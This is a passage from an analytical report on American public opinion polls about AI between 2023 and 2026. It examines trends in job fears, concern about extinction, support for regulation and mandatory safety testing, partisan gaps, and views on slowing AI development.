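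Polls on jobs measure two different fears, and only one rose strongly everywhere. The table shows the percentage of respondents who gave the worried answer to each repeated question. The first three rows cover all adults, and the last three cover only people with jobs.

| Pollster and worry | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup: fewer US jobs within 10 years | 75% | 75% | 73% | 79% |
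| Pew Research Center: fewer US jobs within 20 years | — | 64% | — | 71% |
| Quinnipiac: fewer job opportunities for people | — | — | 56% | 70% |
| YouGov: fewer jobs in own industry | — | 48% | 31% | 41% |
| YouGov: losing own job, hours or pay | 35% | 35%, then 34% | 35% | 36% |
| Quinnipiac: own job becoming obsolete | 24% | — | 21% | 30% |

Americans were more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country's jobs in 2026 than in any earlier year covered here. Gallup's figure rose six points from 2025, more than the four needed to show a real change. It was also four points above its 2023 level, just over the 3.3 needed for that comparison. Job loss is therefore one of the few AI worries that polls can show to be higher than in 2023.

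The biggest change is in the trends that Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) published in March. The share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points in under a year, while the share expecting more opportunities fell from 13% to 7% and the share expecting little difference fell from 24% to 18%.

Young adults account for a good part of the rise. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of under-30s who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. In Gallup's, it rose from 62% to 75% in a single year, while the share expecting AI to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Young people's general worry also rose sharply over the same period, and their expectations about jobs may well be one of the causes.

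Older people's answers are harder to explain. Among Americans aged 50 to 64, Pew's measure of general concern fell nine points between 2024 and 2026, yet the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 69% to 72%. Gallup found a nine-point rise in job pessimism among those aged 45 to 59 in the last year. Many people in late middle age apparently became more at ease with AI in daily life while still expecting it to take jobs, perhaps because they think they will have retired by then.

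The level of pessimism depends on the question. In mid-2026, 58% expected AI to have a negative effect on employment over ten years, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, well below Gallup's 79%. But different wording doesn't always change the level. In a survey that YouGov conducted for CBS News (2026) in May, which had no "not sure" answer, 65% expected fewer US jobs and 18% expected more. A month earlier, YouGov's own survey did offer "not sure", which 18% chose, while 64% expected fewer jobs and 7% expected more. Offering "not sure" made almost no difference to the share expecting fewer jobs, but it may have reduced the share expecting more by over half.

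Fear for one's own job moved much less. YouGov's five readings from July 2023 to April 2026 all lie between 34% and 36%. The 2026 survey included only about 500 people with jobs, so any two readings would have to differ by more than seven points to show a change. Five similar readings are stronger evidence of stability than two, but a rise of two or three points could easily have gone undetected.

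Quinnipiac did find an increase in the share of workers concerned that AI may make their job obsolete, from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026. That increase would be statistically significant even if each poll had only 500 workers and a design effect of 1.5. The increase from 24% in May 2023 to 30% would fall just short of significance under the same assumptions. In 2026, 48% of workers were still not concerned at all.

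In YouGov's polling, the share of people expecting job losses in their own industry fell by 17 points between August 2024 and June 2025 and then rose by 10. Both changes are too large to be sampling error, but workers' concern about their own jobs moved by only one point each time. It would be odd for people to change their minds so much about their industry while barely changing them about their own jobs. The samples or the questionnaires probably changed, so the industry results can't show whether concern rose or fell.

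At any one time, people worry more about AI when the question is less about their own lives. In April 2026, YouGov found that 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States, 41% of workers expected it to do so in their own industry, and 36% of workers were concerned about their own job, hours or pay. These answers are consistent, because AI could eliminate many jobs and still leave most workers in place, and a person may expect losses in twenty years without fearing them now. Only 2% of respondents said they had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI, and 74% said this had happened neither to them nor to anyone they knew.

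The same gap exists among young adults, the group whose pessimism grew fastest. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 29% of under-30s were worried about losing their job or hours to AI, compared with 44% of people aged 30 to 49, but in Pew's June survey the two groups were about equally likely to expect fewer jobs in the country. Many of the youngest adults may be more worried about finding a first proper job than about losing the one they have, but none of these questions measures that.

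### Did near-term worries displace the fear of extinction?

If a more immediate worry had displaced fear of extinction, polls would show that worry rising as fear of extinction fell. Fear of extinction did fall between 2023 and late 2024, but fear for jobs did not rise. Gallup's figure for the country's jobs stayed at 75% in 2023 and 2024, and YouGov's figure for workers' own jobs went from 35% to 34%. Growing fear of unemployment therefore probably doesn't explain the fall in fear of extinction.

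When job fears did rise, starting in spring 2025, concern about extinction was rising or holding steady. The same is true of several other near-term worries YouGov has repeatedly asked about. The figures below are for people who were *very* concerned about each harm, except in the last row, which also includes those who were somewhat concerned.

| Possible result of AI | March 2025 | June 2025 | April 2026 |
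|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| More human dependency on technology | 45% | 50% | 49% |
| Less human creativity and drive | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| Fewer face-to-face interactions | 41% | 46% | 47% |
| The end of the human race (very or somewhat) | 37% | 43% | 45% |

None of the first four rises between March and June 2025 would be statistically significant by itself. The harms are not a neutral selection either, because YouGov singled them out for having risen. Since the same people answered about every harm, a March sample that happened to be less worried than the public could explain all the increases, including the one in fear of extinction. Whether or not the increases were real, the figures for near-term worries and extinction rose together, whereas fear of extinction would have fallen if near-term worries were displacing it.

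People worry more about nearer harms than about extinction. In April 2026, 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race. Among the 15 other harms, the lowest share was 37%, for the reinforcement of biases in society, and the share for jobs was 45%. Without a similar ranking from 2023, this doesn't show that the public has moved on from extinction to more practical worries, because extinction may always have come last.

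These questions would not detect a change in which AI risks people think about most. Respondents can say they are very concerned about every risk, so someone could spend far more time thinking about jobs in 2026 than in 2023 and still give the same answer about extinction. Quinnipiac does make people choose between human misuse and autonomous agents as the greater fear, but only its September 2026 answers are available, so they can't show a change over time.

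## Did support for regulating AI fall?

Support for regulating AI rose after 2023, among Republicans as well as Democrats. In YouGov's surveys, the share of Americans who wanted more regulation of the AI industry rose from 58% in February 2023 to 79% in March 2026. Pew changed its question between two surveys, so the nine-point drop between their results does not show that support fell. The rise is harder to interpret because people who ask for "more" regulation are comparing what they want with the rules they think exist, and the rules also changed over this period.

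### YouGov's industries question

The best trend comes from a YouGov question that asks whether each of a few dozen industries, including AI, should have more regulation, less, or no change. Each respondent sees about half of the list, chosen at random. These are YouGov's own surveys of its opt-in panel, and the figures below come from its *Regulation of Industries* (2023), *Regulation of Industries* (2024) and *Industry Regulation* (2026).

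| Survey dates | People asked about AI | Much more | Somewhat more | No change | Less | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–10 February 2023 | 874 | 33% | 25% | 16% | 10% | 16% |
| 9–12 September 2024 | 1,124 | 49% | 23% | 8% | 5% | 14% |
| 17–20 March 2026 | 683 | 59% | 20% | 8% | 5% | 8% |

The share wanting more regulation of either degree was 58%, then 72%, then 79%. After allowing for YouGov's weighting, the first change had to exceed 5.0 points to be statistically significant and the second 5.4, so both rises pass. (YouGov puts the first rise at 15 points rather than 14, probably because it worked from unrounded figures.)

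The first rise was specific to AI. YouGov (2024) found that views on most other industries had hardly changed since February 2023. The next-largest increase it highlighted was eight points, for groceries. AI overtook pharmaceuticals as the industry Americans most wanted to regulate further, and was still first in 2026, ten points ahead of social media.

The second rise was less unusual. Between September 2024 and March 2026, support for more regulation of the other 39 industries rose by an average of two points, and it rose more for a few of them than for AI, including gambling (13 points) and trucking (11). The increase for AI also came almost entirely from people who had previously been unsure. Among people with an opinion, the share wanting more regulation was 69% in 2023, 85% in 2024 and 86% in 2026. Support did become stronger, with the share answering "much more" rising ten points between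 2024 and 2026.

The main weakness of this series is that it starts in February 2023, before that spring's warnings about extinction. If support had jumped to 80% by the end of the year and then slipped to 72%, these surveys would not show the rise or the later fall. They do cover the policy retreat well, because the September 2024 survey ended 17 days before Governor Newsom vetoed California's safety bill, and the next one came more than a year after Trump returned to office. Support did not fall over that period.

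A second trend question covers only the end of the period. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, up from 60% in December 2025, while 12% wanted less. Even among people who said they love the technology, 57% wanted more regulation. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents and a design effect of 1.5, a six-point change would be just large enough to be statistically significant. Navigator is a progressive project that also advises on political messaging, so its wording should be treated with some caution. But a sponsor's slant is more likely to affect the level of support than the change between two polls that ask the same question.

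### Pew's apparent fall

Pew has twice asked whether people worry more that the government will go too far in regulating AI or that it will not go far enough. In July 2023, 67% worried more that it would not go far enough and 31% that it would go too far (Pew Research Center, 2023). In August 2024, the figures were 58% and 21% (Bevan, 2026, *To AI or Not To AI?*).

In 2023, Pew asked about "chatbots like ChatGPT", and only asked the 3,813 people in its sample who had heard of ChatGPT. In 2024, it asked about AI in general, and its sample of 5,410 represented all adults. The share who chose neither worry, too little regulation or too much, was only 2% in 2023 but about 21% in 2024. Both worries therefore fell by about ten points, which would be strange if the public had come to prefer lighter regulation. Among people who picked a side, the share worried about too little regulation was 68%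 in 2023 and 73% in 2024. That small rise isn't evidence of a trend either, but it removes the case that support fell.

The 2024 figure still shows where opinion stood at the time. Before the presidential election, when Biden's order was in force, nearly three times as many Americans already feared too little regulation as feared too much. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 authors and presenters from AI conferences, and 56% of them were also more worried that the government would not go far enough than that it would go too far.

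### The thermostatic model

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in a 1995 study of American attitudes to government spending. A thermostat calls for more heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops calling once the room warms up, although nobody has touched the setting. In the same way, Wlezien argued, people ask for more of a policy when they have less than they want, and their demand eases when the government provides it. In symbols,

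$$R = P^* - P$$

where $P^*$ is the amount of policy a person wants, $P$ is the amount they have, and $R$ is their demand for more. A survey that asks about "more regulation" measures $R$. It can't show by itself which of the other two changed.

Suppose ten people rate the strictness of AI rules from 0 to 10, and their ideal levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. If they think current rules are at level 4, the six people with ideals from 5 to 10 will tell a poll they want more regulation, so support is 60%. If the government then cuts the rules to level 2, the eight people with ideals from 3 to 10 will want more, and support rises to 80% even though nobody has changed their mind about how strict the rules should be.

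Support for "more" regulation can rise even as people come to want looser rules. If each of the ten also lowers their ideal by one level during the policy retreat, their ideals run from 0 to 9. Seven of these are above level 2, so the share wanting more regulation rises from 60% to 70%. A rise in support for "more" regulation is therefore weaker evidence of lasting concern than an equal rise in worry.

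This problem affects YouGov's and Navigator's trends, and any question about whether the government has done too little. It matters less for questions that describe a particular rule or ask people to choose between safety and speed, because those answers depend less directly on what the government is already doing.

The thermostatic model could explain some of the change after 2024, but it explains the earlier, larger rise poorly. Federal policy became stricter between February 2023 and September 2024, mainly through Biden's order, so under the model support for more regulation should have fallen. Instead it rose by 14 points. People may have wanted much stricter rules than before, or few of them may have noticed the order. Rapid advances in the technology could also have made the same rules look less adequate.

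After Trump's return, opinion on industries other than AI appears to have shifted as the thermostatic model predicts under a president who cuts regulation across the economy. Between September 2024 and March 2026, the share of Americans who wanted *less* regulation fell for 36 of the 39 other industries on YouGov's list, often by five points or more. However, the same sample answered about all the industries, so a sample that happened to favour regulation would produce a similar pattern. There was little room for such a shift on AI, because only 13% of Americans wanted less regulation of it or no change in 2024. That share was still 13% in 2026, but it should have shrunk if satisfied people had begun to feel that the rules were too weak.

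People also have to notice a policy before they can react to it. YouGov found in March 2026 that 48% of Americans thought Trump wanted to decrease government regulation in general, while 24% thought he wanted to increase it. Before he was elected, 52% thought he wanted to decrease it. Americans probably knew no more about what he had done on AI in particular.

### Rules against speed, and other single readings

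The best way to avoid the thermostat effect is to ask about a fixed choice. Gallup asked about one in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that promotes American leadership in technology. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed, and 11% were unsure.

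The sponsor gives this result some extra weight, because a group that wants the United States to win a technology race had no obvious reason to want this answer. Most respondents also cared about the race, with 79% saying it was important for the country to have more advanced AI than others. However, the question was about *maintaining* rules and didn't name any, so people could have had very different rules in mind, including stricter ones than existed. It also combined AI safety with data security, which is popular for its own reasons.

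A Fox News poll in May 2026 offered a similar choice and got a similar result. When voters had to say which aim regulation should put first, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Seventy-seven percent called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly surveyed 1,002 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file.

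Polls on whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI find somewhat smaller majorities. In February and March 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. In April 2025, Quinnipiac found that 69% thought the government was not doing enough, according to Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). The pollsters and their questions differ, so the four-point difference does not show that support fell.

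Public Citizen is an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, so its collection was likely to favour polls that support its position. Some of those polls also come from campaigners. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank concerned about AI risk, reported in January 2024 that 77% of voters wanted the government to do more. But the list also includes a 2025 poll for The Center Square, a conservative-leaning news service, in which 64% of registered voters wanted the government to regulate AI. All the sponsors found majority support, though the size of the majority varied.

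Support for a federal AI agency is another fairly consistent measure, with polls from both ends of the period. In early 2023, a Monmouth University poll found 55% in favour of an agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines (Stein-Perlman, *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, 2023). That August, a YouGov poll of voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute found that 56% supported a federal agency and 14% did not (Axios, *Exclusive poll*, 2023). In autumn 2026, a poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies found 74% of voters in favour of regulation by a bipartisan government agency (MediaPost, *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation*, 2026). The word "bipartisan" probably added a few points, so the 18-point difference between the last two polls is not a measured rise, but it would be hard to read these polls as showing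 a fall.

Two surveys from late 2026 found majority support for government action on AI. In an AP-NORC survey, eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A University of Southern California survey published just before the November midterm elections found that a majority wanted more regulation of AI (Millman, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*).

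People largely agree that AI should be regulated, but they disagree about who should do it. In Gallup's survey with SCSP, 97% thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but only 54% wanted the government to write them. Respondents could evidently choose more than one option, since 53% thought companies should write shared rules together. Fox News found that 54% of voters assigned a great deal of responsibility to the tech industry, slightly more than the 51% who assigned it to the federal government. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts and 33% a new federal agency.

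Worry has grown fastest among adults under 30, yet they are less likely than the oldest adults to favor regulation. In the Fox News poll, 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public first, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over. YouGov found a similar gap in March 2026, when 75% of under-30s and 90% of over-65s wanted more regulation. Support among under-30s had risen from 48% in 2023 to that 75%, but older people's support rose about as much.

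### Did the parties move apart?

Support for more regulation of AI moved in the same direction among Democrats and Republicans. The table shows the share of each group in YouGov's surveys who wanted more regulation.

| Survey | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 63% | 53% | 57% |
| September 2024 | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| March 2026 | 86% | 76% | 77% |

Support rose by at least 20 points in all three groups over three years. The gap between Democrats and Republicans went from 6 points to 15 and then to 9, but the polls included a few hundred people or fewer from each party, so changes smaller than 12 to 14 points can't be distinguished from sampling error.

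The parties seem to have moved at different times. Between the first two surveys, the share of Democrats who wanted *much* more regulation nearly doubled, from 32% to 61%, while the Republican share went from 35% to 37%. The Republican share then rose to 57% by March 2026, while a Republican president was removing AI rules. Republicans did not become less willing to regulate AI over the period in which Pew found them becoming less worried about it in daily life.

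Much of the later Republican rise may have had little to do with AI. Between the same two surveys, the share of Republicans who wanted more regulation of AI rose 12 points, but the share who wanted more regulation also rose 12 points for drug companies and for firearms, 14 for oil and gas, and 18 for health insurance. Republicans could have been reacting to deregulation, as the thermostatic model suggests, or they may have objected less to regulation that their own party would write. Who identifies as Republican may also have changed after the 2024 election.

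Other polls give only single readings by party, and the gap depends heavily on the question.

| Poll and answer | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues, August 2024: worried that government will not go far enough | 58% | 64% | — | 55% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025: keep rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | 88% | 79% | 79% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026: government has done too little | 65% | 77% | 72% | 53% |
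| Balara, May 2026: protect the public before promoting innovation | 80% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026: more regulation | 66% | 74% | 56% | 61% |

The widest partisan gap, 24 points, is in the Annenberg survey, which asked what the government *has done* while Republicans controlled it. Some Republicans probably took this as a question about Trump. The gap was only six points when Fox News asked what regulation should be for. In a March 2026 Vanderbilt University poll, more Republicans (61%) than Democrats (56%) favoured regulating AI, a reversal of the usual order, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026).

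Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, and 22% of each party said the two would have done about the same.

Republicans and Democrats clearly moved in opposite directions on trust in the government to regulate AI well. Pew Research Center found that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in it fell from 70% in August 2024 to 61% in February 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. Among the public as a whole, the share rose from 62% to 67%, a small but statistically significant increase. Most Americans therefore want more regulation but don't expect the government to do it effectively. Steven Kull, who directs the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025), surveyed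 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025 and similarly concluded that people were wary of government regulation but warier of AI without it.

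## Did support for safety testing or for slowing AI down fall?

Large majorities of Americans supported mandatory safety testing of AI in 2025 and 2026, but no trend question shows whether support was higher or lower in 2023. The evidence on the pace of AI development is somewhat better. In mid-2023, about half of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about six in ten or more in most 2026 polls. These figures make a fall unlikely, but they can't be used to measure a rise because they come from different pollsters.

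### The missing baseline for testing

Pollsters seem never to have asked the public the same question about safety testing in both 2023 and 2026. The most likely source of such a question is the AI Policy Institute, which has polled voters on AI rules since 2023. Its *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* announced the institute's first survey, which YouGov conducted with 1,001 voters on 18–21 July 2023. The institute described its core mission there as demonstrating that "the general public has valid concerns about the future of AI" and wants regulation, an aim that could bias the polls it commissions.

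The AI Policy Institute's policy releases in 2023 led with proposals other than testing. *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes* (2023) drew on the July survey, and *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* (2023) drew on a September survey of 1,118 voters.

The main alternative to outside testing is to let companies check themselves, but 82% of voters in the July survey did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The questions are too different to show a trend, and trust in businesses rose slightly over those years in Gallup's series, but distrust of the companies was still widespread.

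In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute polled Americans for Transformer, an AI policy publication, about requiring government approval of advanced AI models. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported strong support in both parties. According to Public Citizen, 73% supported a proposal to require companies to follow safety standards and get a government board's approval before releasing advanced models. Only 7% wanted no regulation of AI.

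The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. About a week before the survey, President Trump had signed an order asking developers to submit their models voluntarily for a federal security review. The Star-Telegram, a Texas newspaper, reported that 76% of Democrats, 64% of Republicans and 63% of independents in the survey supported a "formal review process".

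Republican support was nine points lower than in January 2025, when about 73% of both Democrats and Republicans supported the proposal. This difference doesn't establish that Republican support fell, because the proposals and samples were different. One proposal required a government board to certify that companies had dealt with extreme risks, and the other described a review in more general terms. The January sample was of Americans in general, while the later one was of likely voters.

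### Who should test, and who could stop a release

In a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, Gallup asked who should test AI systems for safety before release. Vigers and Lall report that 72% said independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. People could give more than one answer.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found even more support for outside review. Verasight, a polling company, surveyed 1,690 adults on 18–19 June 2026 and asked how strongly they supported or opposed each of several regulations. It recruits some panel members at random, by postal address and text message, and others through online targeting, so its panel is between a probability-based panel and an opt-in one.

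- 89% supported requiring companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment".
- 89% supported requiring companies to publish the results of safety testing for those systems.
- 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block a system's release "if it is found to pose a risk".

Gallup's 72% and Verasight's 89% can't be compared as a trend because the polls asked different questions. Gallup asked who should do the testing, so its 72% excludes anyone who named only the government. Those people could still have supported Verasight's proposal for independent review.

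Verasight's answer options also seem to have left out "unsure". On publishing test results, the shares for the four degrees of support and opposition add up to 100%, so everyone counted had taken a side. When Verasight did let people say they were unsure or had no opinion, many did. Asked whether they trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Although 80% would let the government block a risky system, only 49% thought it should generally have the final say in safety disputes with companies. Sixteen percent would leave the decision to the companies, and 35% were unsure.

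In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 86% of respondents supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Since support in 2023 could not have exceeded 100%, it can have fallen by at most 14 points by 2026, give or take sampling error, though it could have risen by much more.

### What a forced choice adds

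Some people agree with almost any proposal that sounds reasonable, so asking only whether they support it tends to overstate support. For the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, surveyed 1,099 adults from commercial panels between May and July 2023. According to *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the question was worded in terms of opposition. Those shares add up to 108%, so at least 8 points of agreement came from the wording.

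A forced-choice question makes people pick between policies, so those who tend to agree with any proposal still have to choose one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that advocates AI safeguards, commissioned such a question from the polling company Morning Consult. The nonprofit's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) gives the answers of 750 Republican voters on 8–10 May 2026.

| Preferred approach to oversight of advanced AI | Share |
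|---|---|
| The law should require independent security testing for the most advanced systems | 71% |
| Companies should voluntarily test their own systems for risks | 17% |
| Companies should release systems without any testing standards, mandatory or voluntary | 12% |

The same voters also answered simpler questions. Seventy-seven percent supported a plan to let the federal government test advanced systems for national security risks before release, 81% would let it delay the release of a system that experts considered a serious threat, and 85% supported requiring independent audits, with 7% opposed. In the forced choice, 29% had preferred an approach without mandatory testing, so at least 14% of the sample must have chosen that approach and then, three questions later, supported required audits.

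The forced choice therefore shows a larger minority against mandatory testing than the support-or-oppose question did, about three in ten Republican voters instead of fewer than one in ten. Most supporters of testing still prefer a mandatory system when they can choose a voluntary one. For politicians deciding between the two, the 71% to 17% result is much more informative than the 85% to 7% result.

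The results of a forced-choice question depend on the options it offers, though. Another question in the poll offered a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives new medicines, government approval before release, or "neither". Only 9% chose "neither", because the question did not offer voluntary testing. Adding the other two answers would give 91% support for mandatory checks, 20 points more than in the question that offered voluntary testing.

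Earlier questions may also have raised the 71% figure. The voters had just read that Trump was considering federal testing and had called for some safeguards on advanced AI, which could easily have influenced members of his party. The sponsor also had a stake in the result. Rocco writes in its press release, *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, that the sponsor had written to the White House that week to recommend mandatory testing of frontier models. However, Democrats supported the review process more than Republicans did in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, so a sample of all voters might well have chosen mandatory testing by a larger margin.

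### Caution or speed

Pollsters have asked people to choose between caution and speed since 2023, but with different wording each time. *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a round-up by the research group AI Impacts, includes a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute. After reading brief arguments, 82% of respondents wanted to "go slowly and deliberately" and 8% wanted to speed up. In June 2024, according to *Time*, the institute found that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be first.

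Later polls found similar results. In 2025, Gallup found that 80% favoured keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly. In December of that year, Fox News found that about eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten favoured rapid advancement. Fox News (2025) surveyed 1,001 registered voters, using the same design as its May 2026 poll. It also found that 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier, so support for caution was high at a time when worry had increased.

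These four results lie within seven points of one another, despite differences in wording and sponsor. A collapse in support for caution would probably have shown up in them, but a drop of five or even ten points might not have. In 2024, the AI Policy Institute also described caution as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which could have raised support for reasons largely unrelated to the pace of AI development.

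### Pauses and slowdowns

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. YouGov (2023) asked about the idea on 3 April, in the same large poll as its first extinction question. YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter and quoted their fears, but gave no opposing view. Forty-one percent strongly supported "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development" and 28% somewhat supported it.

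This is one of the few questions about the pace of AI development that anyone has repeated in the same words. Pauketat and colleagues asked it again between May and July 2023, and support was again 69%. Support was therefore stable over a few months in 2023, but these results don't show whether it changed once the policy retreat began.

Other pause questions from the same year got quite different levels of support. The table combines YouGov's April result with figures from AI Impacts. The last column excludes people who did not take a side.

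| 2023 question | Support | Oppose | Support among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: six-month pause, citing the open letter | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov: six-month pause, second reading | 58% | 23% | 72% |
| YouGov: six-month pause, third reading | 56% | 20% | 74% |
| YouGov: six-month pause, fourth reading | 80% | 19% | 81% |
| Rethink Priorities: pause on AI research, after arguments on both sides | 51% | 25% | 67% |
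| AI Policy Institute: legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% | 66% |

Support ranges from 49% to 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how many people took no side, and excluding them narrows the range to 66%–84%. A later poll's result could still fall almost anywhere in the range even if opinion had not changed.

The Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026 is hard to compare with polls from 2023. It offered four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. Thirty percent of respondents said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. The other 23% chose one of the remaining two options or gave no answer.

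YouGov and Quinnipiac asked different questions, so the gap between YouGov's 69% and Quinnipiac's 30% does not show that support for a pause fell by more than half. In 2023, YouGov's respondents could only support or oppose a six-month pause. In 2026, Quinnipiac offered a halt with no fixed end as one option, and people who wanted something milder could choose to slow down instead.

Comparing different polls can just as easily give the false impression that support for slowing AI down rose. When Public First, a research company, offered three options in 2023, 33% wanted to slow AI development, 39% to continue at about the same pace and 11% to accelerate it. Quinnipiac's two cautious answers add up to 77%, more than double Public First's 33%. But the AI Policy Institute had already found in July 2023 that 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. Public First's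 middle option probably drew many people who would have chosen to slow down if the only alternative had been to speed up.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Because that option combined slower development with regulation, some respondents may have supported it only for the regulation.

Late in 2026, Transformer and PF Global published a poll under a headline that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. The poll was part of a series on the 2028 election. Asking what voters want from the next president is different from asking whether they support a pause, so this poll does not continue any series of polls from 2023.

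Some polls ask about stopping a particular kind of AI. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in October 2026 more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 63% of those with an opinion supported a ban on developing general AI smarter than humans. Again, the questions differ too much to show whether support changed. Opposition to such systems evidently doesn't depend on believing that they would kill everyone. In a YouGov (2026) poll ending on 1 June, 22% agreed that they would and 50% disagreed.

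### Is AI developing too fast?

The closest match between 2023 and 2026 is on questions about whether AI is developing too fast. The strongest recent evidence is an AP-NORC survey conducted on 24–28 September 2026. Labow reports that the pollsters interviewed 2,140 adults from NORC's probability-based AmeriSpeak panel, online and by telephone, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% thought the pace was about right.

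| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, May–July 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 60% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| Labow, 24–28 September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

The share answering "too fast" was about 15 points higher in both 2026 surveys than in 2023. Part of that difference arises because 19% were unsure in 2023, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC survey gave an opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, the AP-NORC figure is only about five points above the 2023 figure, which is close to the margin of error for comparing surveys of these sizes. The YouGov figure is 14 points above the 2023 figure.

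Other polls also vary. YouGov found 71% on a similar question on 9–11 May, three weeks before it found 65%. In a Fox News poll, reported in *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, about 60% of registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly and 6% too slowly. The lowest recent figure is from *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), which reported in mid-September that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. That is still no lower than the AIMS figure for 2023.

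Leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown shortly before the AP-NORC survey, which could have raised its result. But YouGov's figures were already as high in May and early June, so those calls probably don't fully explain the 64%.

At the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was developing too fast. The parties were further apart in September, when AP-NORC's figures were 76% and 54%. Trump had opposed a slowdown by then, and some Republicans may have followed him, although two surveys by different pollsters can't establish that.

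The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast is unlikely to have fallen between 2023 and 2026, and is fairly likely to have risen. A rise would not quite show that more people wanted slower development, because answers about "too fast", like answers about "more regulation", depend on what people think is happening now as well as on what they want. If AI seemed to be advancing faster in 2026, more people could call it too fast without having become more cautious. The question about a six-month pause would largely avoid this problem, but it has no comparable result after 2023.

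## Do the answers reflect settled views or the wording of the questions?

The exact percentages in AI polls often depend on how the question is worded, and some respondents have probably never thought about the subject. Changes over time are more trustworthy if the pollster keeps the question and the panel the same. Interviews with the same people four months apart suggest that most Americans have fairly stable opinions of AI, though not necessarily well-informed ones.

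### Non-attitudes

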